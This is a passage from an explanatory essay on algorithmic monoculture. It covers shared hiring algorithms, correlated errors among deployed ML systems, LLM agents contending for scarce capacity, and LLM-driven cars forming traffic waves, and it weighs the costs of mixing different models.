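| The firm uses | Rival uses its own interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own interviewers | 42% | 36% |
| The algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, one of them hires the excellent candidate only 80 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent when both keep their interviewers. If the algorithm is wrong, both firms miss the candidate, whereas with independent interviewers one firm can still hire a candidate the other missed.

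Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied a broad class of hiring models with two firms. They proved that, however accurate the firms' private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that both firms should rationally adopt, even though total welfare (the combined value of the people they hire) would be higher without it. The proof needs two conditions. First, when independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than the second candidate in that ranking. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

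The loss occurs only when the algorithm's accuracy is within a certain range. In the example, if the algorithm were right less than 75 percent of the time, one firm would do better to keep its interviewers while the other used the algorithm. At 70 percent, that mix would find the excellent candidate 88 percent of the time, so improving the algorithm from 70 to 80 percent makes the overall result worse. Above 84 percent, sharing the algorithm is better than having both firms use interviewers.

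The loss can also be small. In one case with three candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that sharing an algorithm lowered welfare by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing made no difference.

Giving agents different information can produce the same benefit as giving them different algorithms, even if they run on the same model. In a hiring example from Ballestero and colleagues, half of the applicants are highly productive, and two firms together hire half of all applicants. Each firm's AI agent reads either CVs or recommendation letters, which are equally informative. If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, 73 percent of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69 percent if both read the same type of document.

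### Is one shared algorithm really worse?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. (Raghavan also co-authored the 2021 result.) Algorithms trained on similar data make similar mistakes, so replacing one algorithm with several helps less than it would if their errors were independent. A shared algorithm could also combine all the separate assessments. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms made the best hires when they all used the average of everyone's estimates. They did almost as well with separate estimates, and worst when they all used a single ordinary algorithm.

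Combining estimates works for hiring because firms can move down a shared list of candidates. It would not relieve a crowded server, because if server A has the better average estimate, every job still goes there.

Rational firms also limit the damage by choosing their own methods. Hedden and Raghavan report that the best possible total value is at most twice what firms achieve when they choose freely, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that shared advice poses no serious risk to welfare in the hiring market it studies. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), welfare can improve greatly if firms use a shared score strategically instead of just following it, for example by pursuing good candidates whom their rivals are less likely to approach.

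Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most compelling. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record. If everyone shares one record, an unlucky start can make everyone abandon the better option for good. Some groups will probably keep using it if each group has its own record. In simulations, the separate groups more often produced enough evidence overall to identify the better option.

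### People whom every system misjudges

If one speech-recognition system cannot understand a customer, the customer can switch to another, but switching does not help if all the systems make the same mistake. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often that happens among commercial systems that recognise speech, facial emotions or the sentiment of text. It covered three systems for each task and 11 datasets in all.

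In every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than independent errors would predict. On one set of spoken digits, their error rates were 22, 26 and 47 percent. All three failed on 12.9 percent of the recordings, compared with the 2.7 percent expected if their errors were independent.

Improving one system did little for the people all three misjudged. Examples that both competitors got wrong made up 27 percent of the errors a system could have corrected, but on average only 10 percent of the errors it did correct. In one case, Amazon's system fixed 78 failures shared by all three systems and created another 78 shared failures.

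Some examples are harder than others, which could make unrelated systems fail together. Toups and colleagues estimated that for difficulty alone to explain the pattern, about a quarter of the examples would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. They consider difficulty a partial explanation. People are not always more varied than machines. When two dermatologists and two models judged the same images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did.

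Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later studied real decisions in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records of about 4 million job applications to 156 employers that used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm used the results to decide whether to recommend them for a position. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 percent were rejected for all four. If each application had an independent 42 percent chance of rejection, the average in the data, the figure would be about 3 percent. Among those who applied for ten, 4 percent were rejected every time, compared with almost nobody if the decisions were independent.

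Very few applicants were assessed by the same model at two different employers, but the different models used much the same information. The vendor kept an applicant's game results for up to 330 days and reused them for other positions. Different models can therefore reject the same applicant because the input has not changed.

The models disagreed enough that, in a test of 939 applicants against 495 models, every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52. But people apply for only a few jobs. An applicant would need to apply for about 25 related positions to reduce the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

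For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections followed the pattern expected if each company had decided independently. The contrast is weaker than it seems, because the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which left employers with little reason to reject the same people.

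Hedden and Raghavan object that universal rejection by an algorithm does not necessarily increase unemployment. If the number of jobs is fixed and firms fill them all, the same number of people go without work under any system, though they may be different people. This objection does not apply to a missed diagnosis or a misheard command, because no quota forces the system to serve someone else instead, or to an overloaded server, because the idle capacity on another server is wasted.

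### Seven small models and a scarce resource

From a simulation with seven agents and room for one to six of them, Johnson concludes that diversity among models makes overload more common when capacity is scarce, which seems to contradict the case for variety.

In the versions with different models, the agents used six language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, one of them twice. The models had between 124 million and 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Each model was given the number of agents that had used the resource in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Separate software, which was given the capacity, turned this prediction into a probability that there would be room.

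Each agent also had a disposition between 0 and 1, where 1 meant following the forecast and 0 meant doing the opposite. If the forecast was a 10 percent chance of room, an agent at 1 would go 10 percent of the time and an agent at 0 would go 90 percent of the time. The scoring was the same as in Mori and Johnson's bar game.

The experiment compared five levels of sophistication. Johnson calculated the overload rate for some versions and ran 20 simulations of 500 rounds at each capacity for the others.

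| Level | Models | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | None |
| 2 | Identical | Agents adjust their dispositions |
| 3 | Different | None |
| 4 | Different | Agents adjust their dispositions |
| 5 | Different | Agents adjust their dispositions and form groups |

Level 1 had the lowest overload rate and level 2 the highest when there was room for three agents or fewer. Levels 4 and 5 did best when there was room for four or more. Johnson therefore recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars sharing two charging stations, but different models that learn if those cars share five stations.

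The success of level 1 does not show that identical models are safe. The paper labels this level "Identical LLMs", but each agent decides at random, independently of the others, and goes with a probability equal to the capacity divided by seven. With two places, each agent goes two-sevenths of the time, so average demand matches capacity. Seven real copies of a model that read the same report could all go together.

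Average demand can also explain why the results reverse as capacity grows. The table compares the tuned coins of level 1 with seven fair coins, and neither population mixes different models. The fair coins send 3.5 agents on average at any capacity.

| Capacity | Overload with tuned coins | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
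| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The tuned coins do better up to a capacity of three and worse from four up, the same crossover that Johnson found. The most sophisticated agents, at level 5, behaved somewhat like fair coins. About three or four of them usually went even when there was room for more, and when there was only one place, they overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds. Followers still won 84 percent of the time at that capacity, largely by staying away. The agents that opposed the forecasts kept going, so much of the overload probably came from their dispositions rather than the variety of models.

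Comparing levels 2 and 4 is the best test of diversity, because agents learn at both levels but only level 4 has different models. Level 4 had fewer overloads, even when capacity was scarce, which suggests the opposite of Johnson's conclusion. The comparison is imperfect because he calculated the level 2 results from formulas but simulated level 4. Comparing levels 1 and 3 would be simpler only if level 1 contained seven real copies of a model.

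Levels 4 and 5 show the effect of forming groups. At level 5, the agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent left over. At a capacity of two, this lowered the overload rate by about 12 percentage points, because no group was large enough to send all seven agents at once. The agents grouped by disposition rather than model family. The smaller OPT model started with a disposition closer to those of the Pythia models and joined them, leaving the other OPT model on its own.

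### When small differences cause a traffic jam

Cars that follow one another on a single road need to match speeds. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (Qi and Guan, 2026) simulated 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres long. Every car used the same model, GLM-4-Flash, with the same prompt. Twice a second, each model read its car's speed and the gap ahead, then chose how much to speed up or slow down. Separate software prevented collisions.

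All the cars started at 30 kilometres an hour with equal gaps. In the first decisions after their choices diverged, their intended speeds typically differed by only 0.06 metres a second. Those differences narrowed some gaps until the safety software braked, and the braking spread backwards from car to car in a series of stop-and-go waves. Average speed fell to about 20 kilometres an hour, compared with 28 when ordinary driving software controlled every car.

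At one point, three cars had similar gaps and were closing them slowly. Two of the models chose to slow down slightly, and the third chose to speed up. Similar cars made opposite choices in about 18 percent of decision rounds.

Jams formed with fewer language-model drivers when the road was more crowded. With 22 cars on the track, 6 of 11 runs became congested when the model drove five cars, and all 10 runs did when it drove six. With ten cars on the track, traffic kept flowing even when the model drove all of them.

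The study used only one language model, so despite its title it does not show that mixing different models causes jams. When Qi and Guan gave ordinary driving programs different but fixed following distances, no waves formed. The language-model drivers, by contrast, changed their responses from moment to moment. Lowering the model's temperature from 0.6 to 0.1 hardly helped, and adding random noise to the ordinary programs produced only small variations in speed. The causal explanation remains incomplete because the researchers did not test a fleet in which all the language-model drivers had to use the same target speed.

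Independent choices help cars spread over several roads, but this jam suggests that they can do harm when cars decide how closely to follow one another.

### What a mix costs

A second model is often less accurate than the best one, and its higher error rate can cancel most of the benefit of less correlated errors, as Gorbett and colleagues' figures showed. In the hiring example, a less accurate method still helps the group. If one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its own interviewers, together they find the excellent candidate 92 percent of the time, more often than with any other combination. But the firm with the interviewers succeeds only 36 percent of the time and would gain by switching to the algorithm.

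A mix is also harder to test. Five models form ten pairs, but if each can run with three different prompts, there are 15 kinds of agent and 105 pairs. Testing every pair may still miss what happens when three or more kinds act together, and an update to any model can change the results.

Different models are also less able to agree than copies of one model, as Ballestero and colleagues found when they rewarded matching answers. Giving each copy private random numbers avoids this problem if the model uses them properly, because an operator can apply them only to the choices that should differ. For example, the copies could pick servers at random and still use the same file format.

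Market pressure can discourage or encourage a mix of models. Buyers often prefer the most accurate model, and in the hiring example both firms choose it even though this lowers their combined success. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom a widely used algorithm overlooks. A crowded server creates a similar incentive, since anyone who leaves it gets faster service.

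An operator that controls all the agents can impose a mix and accept that some will do worse. Separate owners would need an agreement to do the same. If the two firms took turns using the algorithm, each would hire the excellent candidate 46 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when both always use it. But a firm whose turn it was to rely on its interviewers could raise its own chance from 36 to 40 percent by secretly using the algorithm.
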